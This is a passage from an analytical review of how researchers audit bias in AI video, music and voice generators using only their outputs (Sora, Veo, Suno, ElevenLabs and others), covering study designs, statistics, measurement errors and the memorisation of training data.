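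Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that OpenAI shut Sora down because it used a great deal of computing capacity that the company wanted for other work. OpenAI kept Sora as a research project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*, so it probably still has the model and could repeat an outsider's test itself. OpenAI sometimes lets developers arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but its deprecation page does not say whether this applies to Sora.

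The launch page and OpenAI's page for the system card have stayed online longer than the product, so readers can still find the company's figure for how many unsafe clips its filters blocked. But under the shutdown schedule, outsiders had no way to check that figure after September. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says that the company will permanently delete data from people's use of Sora after any final export period. An auditor who did not export their clips from the app could lose the evidence for a published result.

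A published audit of Sora 2 is still evidence of what the service produced on the dates of the test. Other researchers can recount the saved clips and dispute the labels, but they cannot collect a larger sample, try a different wording or find out whether the rewriter caused a skew. Nobody can rerun the study to correct a mistake in how the prompts were sent. The findings also do not carry over to a successor, so a revived Sora would need its own audit even if it kept the name.

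Image audits have the same problem. DALL-E 3, one of the three services that Urman and colleagues tested, closed on May 12, 2026, four months before their paper appeared. OpenAI scheduled GPT-Image 1.5 to close on December 1. The researchers published the prompts, the rewritten versions and their code, so others can still repeat the text analysis and run the rewritten prompts through open models. They withheld the images to avoid spreading stereotypes, which is defensible but prevents outsiders from rechecking what the original pictures showed. Auditors with the same concern could deposit their clips in a researcher-only archive, together with the date, country, model version and settings for each request, and a record of every refusal.

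## Measuring bias in generated video from outputs alone

Journalists, academics and a software company have published output audits of video generators despite these limits. In the simplest design, the auditor enters a prompt that names a job but no sex or race, and counts who appears.

### Counting people

For WIRED's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025), reporters ran 25 prompts ten times each on the first version of Sora and noted each person's apparent gender, skin colour and age. All ten flight attendants were women, and none of the ten pilots were. Chief executives, professors, and political and religious leaders were always men, while nurses, receptionists and childcare workers were always women. Half of the women in the job clips were smiling, and none of the men were. The main weakness is that ten clips per prompt can reveal a strong lean but are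 too few to measure it. If Sora put a woman in a quarter of its pilot clips, a set of ten would still include no women about 6% of the time.

Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, also ran each prompt ten times on Sora. They wrote twelve prompts, such as "A confident person" and "A CEO working", each built around a word for appearance, behaviour or occupation, and counted the men and women in the 120 clips. Every nurse and secretary was a woman and every muscular person was a man, while "ugly" people were evenly split between men and women. The samples are as small as WIRED's, and the paper describes doctors inconsistently, as "somewhat balanced" in the results and predominantly male in the discussion.

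Kapwing's *AI Diversity Report* covers Veo 3, Sora 2, Kling and Hailuo. In October 2025, Kapwing's researchers asked each system for up to 25 members of a profession in a single clip ("25 CEOs", for example) and recorded the gender and race they perceived. Across the four systems, 89.16% of the CEOs were men. Women were 21.62% of the lawyers, compared with 41.2% of real American lawyers. In high-paying jobs, 77.3% of the people appeared white, compared with 53.73% in low-paying jobs.

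Kapwing does not state how many clips or people it counted, but the percentages imply a minimum for each group. The smallest group that yields 89.16% is 83 people, 74 of them men. The smallest that yields 21.62% is 37 lawyers, 8 of them women. Either group would fit into four clips, one per system. The real numbers may be larger. But if the 37 lawyers came from four clips, and ρ in the formula for crowds was 0.5, the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points, more than the 20-point gap between the generated lawyers and the real profession.

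Kapwing sells video software that gives customers access to such models, so it has a commercial reason to publish on the subject, but its findings are unflattering to all four systems.

Its combined figures also hide large differences between the systems. Compared with the American workforce, Sora 2 over-represented women among dishwashers by 53 percentage points, while Hailuo under-represented them among teachers by 61. Using 3,200 still images generated from four equivalent prompts, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that one Google model and one OpenAI model could have opposite demographic skews. An average over several systems can therefore look balanced even when each system is skewed.

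### Dances, rituals and plots

Counting people misses much of what a video can get wrong. The Markup's dance test produced one clip per prompt from each of four closed systems. A reviewer marked the 36 clips pass or fail on six criteria, and dancers who knew the cultural dances checked the clips of those dances. All but one of the clips showed someone dancing, but none showed the dance in the prompt. Emily Clarke, a member of the Cahuilla Band of Indians, said that none of the clips of the band's bird dance were "anywhere close". The systems also failed at the Macarena and the chicken dance, so the test cannot show whether they depict Indigenous or Mexican dance worse than American pop dances.

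Han, Su and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark, *CultureVidBench*, that allows comparisons between cultures. They wrote 1,000 prompts about food, greetings, weddings and other customs in 12 countries and ran them on seven models. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave Veo 3.1 Fast 0.77 and Kling 3.0 0.70 for showing the cultural element in the prompt. The four open models scored between 0.36 and 0.49. Scores were lower for under-represented regions, and rituals were harder to depict than objects. The prompts draw on Wikipedia and the Cultural Atlas website, so a clip scores well if it matches a standard description of a culture, even if that description is narrow.

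*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) includes a small case study of bias in the plots of videos. Each prompt describes two people without saying which of them did what. In one story, an optometrist and a truck driver help a church raise money. One does well, and the other mixes up dates and forgets tasks. The researchers recorded whether the system gave the failing role to the truck driver, which would fit the stereotype, or to the optometrist. In the other two stories, a 22-year-old and a 50-year-old apply for a creative job, and either a blind person or a nurse relies heavily on others. The researchers generated four versions of each story with both Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1, for a total of 24 clips.

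The researchers coded 14 clips as following the stereotype and 10 as reversing it. Tossing a coin for each clip would give 14 or more about 27% of the time, so the total is weak evidence. The details of the clips are more informative, and an auditor who only counted roles would miss them. In the truck driver story, Veo added canned laughter after the driver failed. Nurses who relied on others mostly did so at work, for instance on a supervisor, while blind people needed help making coffee or walking down the street.

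Three stories are too few to generalise from, and coding a plot takes more interpretation than counting pilots. But in their main study, which used still images, Park and colleagues found that commercial models followed stereotypes 18 percentage points more often in four-panel comics than in single photos. Audits that use only prompts for a person at work may therefore underestimate the bias in clips that tell a story.

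### The Video Embedding Association Test

Manual coding is slow, so Sun, Saxon and colleagues measure bias with embeddings in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026). Their Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT) adapts a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair ideas such as "flower" and "pleasant".

The test needs four sets of clips. Two target sets, X and Y, show the things under study, such as surgeons and nurses. Two attribute sets, A and B, show what the targets might be associated with, such as men and women. Sun and colleagues used 30 five-second clips per set. They represented each clip by the average of the embeddings of 20 frames, taken a quarter of a second apart. They computed the embeddings with CLIP, a public model trained on images and their captions.

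Cosine similarity measures how nearly two embeddings u and v point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

To get u · v, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Each target clip E then receives a score:

s(E) = average of cos(E, a) over the clips a in A − average of cos(E, b) over the clips b in B

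A positive score means that the clip is closer to A than to B. The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

In a small example, each embedding has two numbers and each attribute set has one clip: (1, 0) for men and (0, 1) for women. A surgeon clip at (4, 3) has length 5. Its similarity is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 to the men's clip and 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 to the women's clip, so its score s is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If a second surgeon clip scores 0.4 and two nurse clips score −0.2 and 0, the surgeons average 0.3 and the nurses −0.1, a difference of 0.4. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.26, so d is about 1.5.

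To check whether chance could produce such a difference, the researchers divide the same target clips into two equal sets in other ways and calculate how often the difference would be larger. The four clips in the example can be divided in only six ways, too few to rule out chance, but two sets of 30 allow more than 10¹⁷ divisions. For a single occupation, they use a version with one target set and compare the average of its scores with their standard deviation.

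Sun and colleagues typed their prompts into Sora by hand, because it had no public API at the time, and collected 3,660 clips. As expected, the flower clips were closer than the insect clips to clips of pleasant things (d = 1.54). By the same measure, clips of European Americans were closer to the pleasant clips than those of African Americans were (d = 1.13), and clips of women were closer than those of men (d = 1.07).

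They then tested 17 occupations and 7 awards, asking for "the face of" a lawyer or a laureate on a grey background. The gender effect sizes for the occupations correlated with the percentage of men in the American workforce at r = 0.93, and the race effect sizes with the percentage of white workers at r = 0.83. Five stereotypically white occupations leaned towards European Americans by 0.93 on average, and five stereotypically Black ones by 0.27. For the Turing Award and the six Nobel Prizes, the effect sizes correlated with the percentage of male laureates at 0.88 and of non-Black laureates at 0.99. The science and economics awards leaned towards men and European Americans, while the Peace Prize leaned towards women and African Americans.

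These correlations show that Sora's leans rise and fall with real statistics, but not that its proportions are realistic, because doubling every lean would leave the correlations unchanged. The 0.99 correlation also depends heavily on the Peace Prize. Black laureates have received 10.8% of the Peace Prizes awarded to individuals, but no more than 3.3% of any other award on the list.

The plain prompts are another weakness, because they produce a face on a grey background, which few customers want. To check whether the results held for fuller scenes, the researchers had people rate 30 clips, such as one of a lawyer crossing a courtroom, and the raters saw much the same skews.

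### Why debiasing prompts can backfire

Sun and colleagues also tested whether users can correct the skew by adding "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" to each prompt. The results shifted towards women and African Americans in almost every case. This brought male-dominated jobs such as engineer close to neutral, but results for nurses and elementary school teachers, which already leaned female, leaned further. The gender effect size for the Peace Prize went from −0.10 to −0.26, and results for janitors and postal workers went from a slight European American lean to an African American one.

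A constant shift would explain most of this. If the sentence lowers every effect size by about the same amount c, then

new d = old d − c

If c is 0.4, a job that starts at 0.5 ends near neutral at 0.1, while a job that starts at −0.5 ends at −0.9. The sentence does not specify a group or a target share, so the result depends on what the word "unbiased" is associated with in Sora's training or its prompt rewriter. That seems to have been more women and more Black people, whatever the job. A correction that worked for every job would have to vary with each job's starting value.

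When Nadeem and colleagues added "It could be male or female" to their CEO prompt, all ten clips still showed men. Naming the sex, as in "A male nurse", worked, but the user then has to choose the sex for every clip.

### The choice of yardstick

Whether the change for janitors made the bias worse depends on the standard of comparison. In the American workforce figures that Sun and colleagues used, 60.5% of janitors are white and 17.9% are Black, so Sora's original lean towards European Americans was in the right direction relative to the workforce. If the standard is equal shares, a small lean either way is equally wrong.

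Workforce statistics can also change how we interpret WIRED's results. Only 5.2% of American airline pilots are women, so a system that matched the workforce exactly would produce ten male pilots in a row about 59% of the time. By this measure, the all-male pilots are not evidence of bias. The professors are strong evidence of it, because women are 47.5% of college and university teachers and the same system would produce ten male professors only about once in 600 attempts.

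Matching the demographics of generated pilots to the real workforce makes sense for a documentary about aviation, but much less for an advert meant to recruit pilots. It also makes the results of past exclusion the target, and American workforce figures are a poor standard for customers in other countries.

*FAIRT2V* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2026) and *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), two studies of open video models, use equal shares as the baseline instead. Cai and colleagues argue that if the prompt says only "a person", any departure from equality reveals something the model has added, though they do not claim that equal shares are realistic. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but the result depends on how researchers draw the categories. Cai and colleagues use seven ethnic groups, three of which are East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, so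 equal shares would make 43% of people Asian. With a single Asian category, the figure would be 20%.

The least disputable way to judge a generated video is to compare it with its prompt. In WIRED's test, seven of the ten clips for "A fat person running" showed people who were clearly not fat, and four of the ten for "A white person running" showed a Black runner in white clothes. These are errors under any view of fair representation. But most bias audits concern attributes the prompt doesn't specify, so the prompt can't be used to judge them. A clip can also match its prompt and still be a stereotype. For example, all ten disabled people in WIRED's test were in wheelchairs, and none of them were moving.

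No single standard suits every use of a video generator, but auditors can at least publish the raw counts so that readers who prefer a different standard can apply it.

### Errors in the measurement

A generated person has no gender or ethnicity to look up, so coders can only record how the person looks to them. Some clips show too little for even that. In WIRED's sample, several surgeons wore masks that hid their faces, and many runners were silhouettes or just a pair of legs. If a system obscures women more often than men, dropping the unclear clips will bias the count. WIRED also acknowledged that the six-step skin scale it borrowed from dermatology does not cover yellow and red hues.

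Software is much better at labeling gender than ethnicity. Cai and colleagues had three vision-language models label their clips by majority vote and compared the labels with those of three human annotators on 400 clips. The software agreed with the human majority on 99.0% of clips for gender and 83.3% for ethnicity. Even the ethnicity figure may be too high, because the annotators only had to confirm whether a clip matched the description in its prompt, which is easier than judging a stranger's ethnicity with no hint.

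Automatic labels can reverse a finding. Zhong and colleagues tested a debiasing method that adds "male person" or "female person" to the prompt at random, and measured how far the results were from an even split, where 0 is perfect balance. According to labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method made the results for teachers less balanced, raising the score from 0.007 to 0.036, which Zhong and colleagues call over-correction. But with human labels, the score fell from 0.009 to 0.002, so the over-correction may be an artifact of Gemini's labels.

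An AI judge might also favour its own developer's generator. Han and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro alongside human raters, and Gemini gave higher scores than they did, rating Google's Veo 0.92 for cultural accuracy where they rated it 0.77. But the gap was slightly larger for Kling, which Gemini rated 0.88 and the human raters 0.70, so these scores show no sign that Gemini favoured Google's model.

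The embedding test can also mislead, because CLIP responds to everything in the frame. Human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 doctor clips that Sun and colleagues collected, yet the gender effect size was −0.04, so an auditor relying on that number would have found no association. The researchers traced this to clothing. Their reference clips showed men and women in general, so the comparison also picked up the doctors' work clothes. When they used clips of male and female doctors instead, the effect size rose above 0.8.

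CLIP may also have biases from its own training data. If it places Black faces closer to unpleasant scenes, the test will show a racial bias even when Sora's clips of Black and white people are equally pleasant. Sun and colleagues checked the method against human ratings of ten subjects and found a correlation of 0.91. But five of the subjects were very pleasant, such as beaches, and five were very unpleasant, such as war, which makes a high correlation easy to get. None was a social group. They also compared the occupation and award results with human judgements, which agreed in direction, but they report no such check for the link between race and pleasantness. Auditors could check that link by running the method on real footage of Black and white people with matched expressions and lighting. Any effect there would come from CLIP or the footage, not Sora.

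### What caused the skew

Measuring a skew, even perfectly, does not identify its cause. The experts WIRED consulted suggested several causes, including skewed training data, missing labels, fine-tuning and content moderation, and any of these could produce the same ten male pilots. OpenAI told WIRED that it was researching how to change its training data and adjust users' prompts to reduce bias, but gave no details.

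Researchers often attribute bias in generated video to the training data, even when they can see only the outputs. *VABench* (2025), a benchmark for video with sound, found that Veo 3 mostly generates people with Caucasian features, while ByteDance's Seedance mostly generates people with Asian features. The paper suggests that each company trained on more footage from its own part of the world. That is plausible, but the raters who guided fine-tuning and the examples used to build each company's prompt rewriter may also have differed by region, which could produce the same pattern.

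Cai and colleagues provide the best evidence that outputs alone cannot show where a model's bias comes from. They took one open video model and tuned separate copies of it with different reward models, which stand in for human raters. They then prompted each copy with 42 everyday activities, such as baking or reading, without specifying the person's sex. The table converts their average scores into the percentage of people shown as men.

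| Version of the model | Shown as men |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 96% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 69% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 61% |
| Tuned with a reward model built to prefer men | 98% |
| Tuned with a reward model built to prefer women | 65% |

All six versions share their original training footage. An outsider who saw only clips from the 61% and 96% versions might easily conclude that the developers had trained them on very different footage.

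The same paper shows that a model's gender skew can be the opposite of the skew in its training footage. In WebVid-10M, a public collection of training clips, women appeared doing the 42 activities slightly more often than men. Two models trained on it showed men about 74% and 88% of the time. Cai and colleagues suspect that the male skew came from the image models underlying the video models, but they did not test this.

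Zhong and colleagues tested the text encoder of the open model Open-Sora by measuring whether its embedding of a neutral prompt lay closer to the embedding of the "male" or "female" version. For the four occupations they generated clips of, the embedding leaned towards the gender that appeared most in the clips, which was male for CEOs and doctors and female for nurses and teachers. When they shifted only the embedding towards neutral, CEOs went from all men to a split of about 78 to 22 by human labels, calculated from the paper's balance score.

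The paper concludes that the encoder is the primary source of the bias, but its experiment shows only that changing the embedding can reduce the skew. Typing "a woman CEO" would also change the embedding and the clip, even if the original skew came entirely from the training footage.

Researchers can separate the causes better by changing one stage of an open model and holding the others fixed:

| Suspected cause | Comparison that would test it | Closest existing evidence |
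|---|---|---|
| Training footage | Train two copies on collections that differ only in who appears | Cai and colleagues compared one collection with the outputs of two models |
| Captions | Train two copies on the same footage, one with gendered words removed from the captions | None in these studies |
| Text encoder | Train the same generator with two different encoders | Zhong and colleagues altered the embedding but did not retrain |
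| Preference tuning | Compare copies from before and after tuning | Cai and colleagues did this |
| Prompt rewriting | Run the original and rewritten prompts through one model | Urman and colleagues did this for still images |

Retraining is expensive, although a small model might be enough to show whether captions matter. Comparing published versions from before and after tuning requires only generating and labelling clips.

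These experiments would show what can cause a skew in video models and roughly how large the effect can be, but not what caused the skew in Veo or Kling, which may use different encoders, captions and raters. If a closed service returns its rewritten prompts, an auditor can at least check whether the rewriter specified a man. To separate the effects of footage, captions and tuning, an auditor would need the developer's saved copies of the model from each stage of training and the data used at each.

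## Measuring bias in generated music and speech from outputs alone

A music service may render country music well but turn a ghazal, a form of sung poetry popular in South Asia, into pop. A request for a nurse's voice may produce a woman's voice nearly every time. A voice sold as Nigerian may sound British. Auditors have measured all three kinds of bias from outputs, but much of the work on speech covers only open models. As with video, they cannot tell from a skew in the outputs which stage of development caused it.

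### Non-Western music in research datasets

Some of the best-known figures describe datasets rather than outputs. *Missing Melodies* (Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury, 2024) collected 152 papers that introduced music datasets, totalling over a million hours of audio, and sorted the music by genre and region. It put the Global South's share at 14.6%, and counted about 6,100 hours of European music and 28 hours of African music.

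These regional figures cover only about 11,500 hours of audio, roughly 1% of the total. The share also depends on how researchers count. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) cites a 2025 analysis, also of 152 dataset papers, that put the same regions at only 5.7%.

Both figures describe open research datasets. They do not show how much African or South Asian music Suno and Udio trained on, because neither company has published a list of its recordings. A commercial collection could be more or less varied than the research datasets.

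### Four music services compared with real recordings

Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Bias beyond Borders*, tested commercial services directly. They used Google's Gemini to write a short style description and matching lyrics for each of about 9,300 artists in 79 countries, based on the artist's profile. They gave these texts to Suno v4, Udio v1.5, Mureka v6 and Riffusion, which produced 73,792 songs in 147 languages, and then compared the songs with the artists' most-viewed real tracks.

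One of their measures, the Fréchet Audio Distance, compares the average and the spread of two sets of embeddings. If each embedding were a single number, the distance would be

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is a set's average and σ its standard deviation. If real ghazals averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the distance would be 4 + 1 = 5. A service can therefore score badly by missing the style or by producing too little variety. The second measure, the Kernel Audio Distance, does the same job without assuming that the embeddings follow a bell curve.

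Output from all four services came closer to real music from Northern America than to real music from Africa or southern Asia. On the kernel measure, Udio's distances with three embeddings were 5.8, 2.6 and 4.8 for Northern America, and 9.6, 8.3 and 8.8 for sub-Saharan Africa. Suno's ghazals and operas were closer to real pop than to real ghazals and operas. K-pop scored nearly as well as mainstream genres, while Australian pub rock scored badly, so the divide was not simply between Western and non-Western music. The amount of a style available online may matter more than where it comes from.

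Some of the regional gap could have other causes. If the real tracks from a region are mostly old or rough recordings, a clean generated song will be far from them even when the style is right. Prompts for artists with short biographies may also have been vaguer. The Fréchet distance tends to be too high for small sets, and countries had between 75 and 2,861 songs each. The kernel measure is much less affected by set size and showed the same pattern. Human listeners confirmed only a selection of examples. The gap is probably real, since it appeared across four services and two measures, but its size is uncertain.

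### What Suno and Udio users ask for

Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*, studied what people make with Suno and Udio. They collected the prompts, tags and lyrics of 101,953 songs that users published between May and October 2024 (81,434 from Suno and 20,519 from Udio). The services' terms forbid such collection, but the researchers relied on European copyright rules that permit it for research.

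It is tempting to read the results as a measure of the services' bias, but many of them reflect users' choices:

| Feature | Finding | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the lyrics | English in 71% of Udio songs and 47% of Suno songs | Often unclear, because the user or the service may have written the lyrics |
| Style tags | Mostly genres, moods and instruments | On Suno, the user, with suggestions from the service; on Udio, often the service, working from the user's prompt |
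| Replacement of artists' names | 1,000 cases on Udio, covering 703 artists | Udio |

The paper also mislabels the language of 3.26% of Suno songs as "Indian", although the code next to it, "ind", stands for Indonesian. With that corrected, the 15 most common languages include none from South Asia or Africa. Suno may be bad at singing in Hindi, or it may have had few Hindi-speaking users in 2024. Published songs cannot show which explanation is right, because users who got poor results would probably not have published them.

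Udio itself clearly adds the tags that replace artists' names. These tags often specify the singer's sex, but they match the artist the user asked for, so an auditor counting default singers should exclude those songs. Neither Casini and colleagues nor Solak and colleagues counted singers' voices. To find the default, an auditor could request "a love song" many times, without naming a singer or a language, and record who sings and in what language.

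### Accents in commercial voice services

Speech researchers have tested commercial services by surveying listeners. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, generated 58 clips with the ready-made voices of two services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. In the first of two surveys, 250 people each heard five voices labeled with the listener's own accent. They were not told this, and chose which of five accents they heard. The table shows how often their choices matched the labels.

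| Accent on the label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Listeners who disagreed mostly heard an American or British accent. The researchers used at most six voices per accent from each service, so the 0% could come from a few badly labelled voices. The study also dates from 2024, and both services may have changed since. Even so, an Australian customer who picked one of those ElevenLabs voices would not have got an Australian accent.

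The same listeners rated each voice on nine aspects of naturalness and clarity, and their average ratings did not differ significantly between accents. An audit that measured only quality would therefore have found no accent bias. ElevenLabs' African voices scored well, but most listeners thought the speakers were American or British.

In the second survey, another 250 people compared recordings of real speakers with clones of their voices. On average, they rated the clones' reproduction of the accent at 69% for Speechify and 78.5% for ElevenLabs, with little variation between accents. But listeners who do not know the speaker may miss errors. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026) cites a study in which people told real recordings of their own voice from synthetic versions with 87% accuracy, mainly by accent and rhythm.

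Michel and colleagues also interviewed 26 people and played them clones of their own voices. Several said that Speechify had neutralised their accent or given them the wrong one. Some thought these polished voices would suit a work presentation, which suggests that people can like a clone that has lost their accent.

### The gender of prompted voices

Some speech systems create a voice from a written description. Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, tested four versions of Parler-TTS, an open system, with prompts such as "Act like a nurse". They generated 500 clips for each of 109 occupations, using five phrasings, ten neutral sentences and ten repetitions. Software labelled each voice male or female.

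They compared each occupation with three baselines for the model's default: no description, prompts such as "Act like a person", and unrelated sentences about things like weather. Nurses, nannies and receptionists leaned female in all four versions, and fishermen leaned male against most of the baselines. The choice of baseline affected some results. In one version, electricians leaned male against the unrelated sentences but not against the other two baselines.

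A model can lean towards male voices for a job, relative to a baseline, and still give most workers in that job female voices. In the large version of Parler-TTS, electricians leaned male against all three baselines. But when Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the same version with their own prompts in *The Binding Effect*, 86% of its electricians had female voices. The two results can both be right, because this model produces female voices for most jobs. Its electricians have male voices too often compared with the model's own default, but female voices too often compared with an even split, and far too often compared with the real workforce.

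Chen and colleagues also tested prompts that combined cues. In PromptTTS++, another open system, "nurse" alone produced a female voice 99% of the time, but describing the nurse as high-status and reckless reduced that to 17%. The other three models they tested still produced female voices 85% to 91% of the time for similar combinations. Auditors would miss the reversal if they tested only job titles, and could mistake it for a general pattern if they tested only PromptTTS++.

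To measure such interactions, the researchers convert P, the share of female voices, to log-odds:

L = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

Under the paper's method, if two cues act independently, the log-odds (L) for the combined prompt should equal the sum of the log-odds for each cue alone. In the large Parler-TTS, "high status" alone gave 83% female voices, and female-leaning jobs alone gave about 99%. Adding their log-odds predicts 99.8% for the combined prompt, but the observed share was 91%. The paper treats this difference as an interaction between the cues. But both separate values include the model's general lean towards female voices, so the sum counts that lean twice, and some of the difference would appear even if the cues did not interact.

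A system can also produce the requested gender every time and still give women's voices less variety than men's. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Controllability*, prompted seven open systems for the same kind of voice thousands of times and measured how varied the results were. Their main measure, the Vendi score, is roughly the number of clearly distinct voices in a set. In Qwen3-TTS, female voices scored 16.6 and male voices 28.1. Five of the seven systems produced less varied female voices than male ones, and all seven were less varied than real speech. When prompts named an accent, North American English was the only one that every system produced reliably. The researchers left out ElevenLabs and other closed services because of the cost, the limits on access and the risk of unannounced updates.

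One study, *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (Ross, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), covers ElevenLabs. For each clip, 120 listeners in the United States and Canada chose three adjectives from a list of 36. Six of the ten voices, three female and three male, came from categories such as "flirty" and "temptress". When these six read a neutral passage, sexualised words such as "seductive" made up 36% of listeners' choices for the female voices and 18% for the male ones.

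ElevenLabs publishes the prompts behind these voices, so outsiders can see part of the cause. All three female prompts ask for a "breathy" voice. The result is therefore evidence about the personas ElevenLabs chose to offer, not about what the model produces when a prompt simply asks for a woman. Three voices of each sex are also too few to represent the whole library.

### Why sound is harder to measure than video

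The categories for auditing sound are even less settled than those for video, such as ethnicity, which auditors argue about. Michel and colleagues treated "African" as a single accent because the services did. Speechify's African voices were labelled Kenyan, Nigerian or Tanzanian, while ElevenLabs offered only Nigerian ones. An Indian interviewee found that a voice assistant's one Indian accent sounded nothing like her own and sometimes felt like mockery. Music has the same problem on a larger scale. Solak and colleagues found more than 991 genre labels among the artists they studied, and a label such as "folk" means something different in each country.

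Listeners also disagree, partly because of who they are. Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026), in *CodecMOS-Accent*, collected 19,600 sets of ratings from 25 people, 19 of them American, who compared clips with a recording of the same speaker. Listeners who shared the speaker's accent rated the accent match 4.24 out of 5 on average, while other listeners rated it 3.96. A smaller difference appeared even when both clips were real recordings. An audit with mostly American listeners could therefore make American voices look better than they are. In the study by Ross and colleagues, men attracted only to women were the most likely to describe the sexualised female voices in sexual terms.

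Software is more consistent than listeners but has its own gaps. About 68% of the clips used to train PANNs, one of the embeddings Solak and colleagues used, contained a guitar, piano or drums. According to Mehta and colleagues, fewer than 3% contained a sitar, tabla, accordion or bagpipes. An embedding that barely detects a sitar could exaggerate the difference between real and generated ghazals or miss a serious error. *Universal Music Representations?* (2025) tested five broadly similar audio models on six collections of music from around the world, and they did worse on the non-Western ones. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that the Fréchet distance changes with the embedding and the reference recordings, and agrees only weakly with listeners' preferences.

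Software that analyzes speech can fail without any obvious sign. Before measuring variety, Lin and colleagues tested 11 programs that compute voice embeddings on sets of real recordings with 6 to 240 speakers. For three of them, the Vendi score, a measure of variety, hardly rose as the number of speakers grew. An auditor using one of those three might have concluded that male and female voices were equally varied. Huang and colleagues found that scores from accent software matched listeners' ratings well when averaged over a whole system (a correlation of 0.81), but poorly for single clips (0.31).

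### A blind listening test

Auditors can get around the weak software by having musicians judge the traditions they know. Suppose an auditor asks Suno for "a wedding song" in each of five traditions: ghazal, Congolese soukous, Turkish folk, Irish folk and American country. For each tradition, the auditor generates 30 half-minute clips and finds 30 real ones by little-known performers, matched for loudness and recording quality. Six musicians from that tradition rate all 60 clips from 1 to 5 on tuning, rhythm, ornament, instruments and pronunciation.

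The musicians should not know which clips are generated. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes earlier studies in which experts were more critical of AI music than other listeners, and in which Irish folk musicians showed a bias against it. Musicians may still recognize generated clips by their flaws, so the auditor should ask them afterwards to guess which clips were generated. If they usually guess correctly, prejudice against AI music may explain part of any low score.

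For each tradition, the auditor calculates

gap = average rating of real clips − average rating of generated clips

If the country musicians give real clips 4.5 and generated ones 3.5, the gap is 1.0. A stricter ghazal panel might give 3.8 and 1.3, a gap of 2.5. Comparing the gaps instead of the raw ratings adjusts for one panel being stricter. If clips' average ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, the difference between two gaps has a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so a difference of 1.5 would be clear evidence that Suno renders ghazals worse than country. This margin does not account for the choice of musicians, and a second panel would show how much that matters. The separate ratings would show whether the tuning, the rhythm or something else was at fault.

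The auditor should also repeat the requests in Urdu, Turkish and the other relevant languages. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), a listening study of MusicGen, warns that English prompts may have pushed the model's music towards Western interpretations. If Suno's ghazals improved when requested in Urdu, that would show it can make better ones than its English-speaking customers get.

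This test measures how well Suno renders a tradition that the customer names. To find out which tradition it produces when the customer names none, the auditor would also have to request just "a wedding song" and have the panels sort the results by tradition.

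## What recognisable outputs reveal about training data

Outsiders can rarely learn much from a skew in a system's outputs about the recordings it was trained on. They can learn more from a clip that closely matches a particular film or song, because video and audio generators memorise some of their training data.

### Why generators memorise

Diffusion training favours copying. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a powerful enough model with the lowest possible training error would generate nothing but exact training items. For a noisy latent hₜ, the best estimate of the original clip is a weighted average of all the training clips. Clip i gets a weight proportional to

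nᵢ × exp(−|hₜ − αₜhᵢ|² ÷ 2σₜ²)

where nᵢ is the number of copies of the clip in the collection, hᵢ is its latent, and αₜ and σₜ are the weights on the clip and the noise.

Suppose each clip is a single number, and the collection holds one clip at 0 and another at 10. Late in the process, with αₜ close to 1 and σₜ at 1, an unfinished clip is at 6. The weights on the clips at 0 and 10 are proportional to e⁻¹⁸ and e⁻⁸, so the clip at 10 gets more than 99.99% of the total. The remaining steps move the unfinished clip to 10, making it a copy of the clip in the collection.

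Real networks only approximate this average, and researchers still disagree about why well-trained ones mostly produce new clips. But the formula shows which clips are most at risk of being reproduced. A clip with 100 copies in the collection gets 100 times the weight of a clip that appears once. In a small collection, each clip has fewer similar clips to blend with. A caption restricts the average to clips that fit it, so if a distinctive caption fits only one clip, the best estimate is that clip.

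Experiments point to the same causes. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) cites studies that attribute memorisation in image models to specific captions and small datasets. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that audio diffusion models memorise more as their training sets shrink. In music, lyrics work like a very specific caption. According to *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), the open song generator YuE can replicate a song when the prompt contains its exact lyrics.

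A copy can also be partial. *TACO* (2026), a study of image models, distinguishes global memorisation, which reproduces a whole picture, from local memorisation, which reproduces one region while the rest varies. A familiar watermark on an otherwise new scene is an example of local memorisation.

### Copies from open video models

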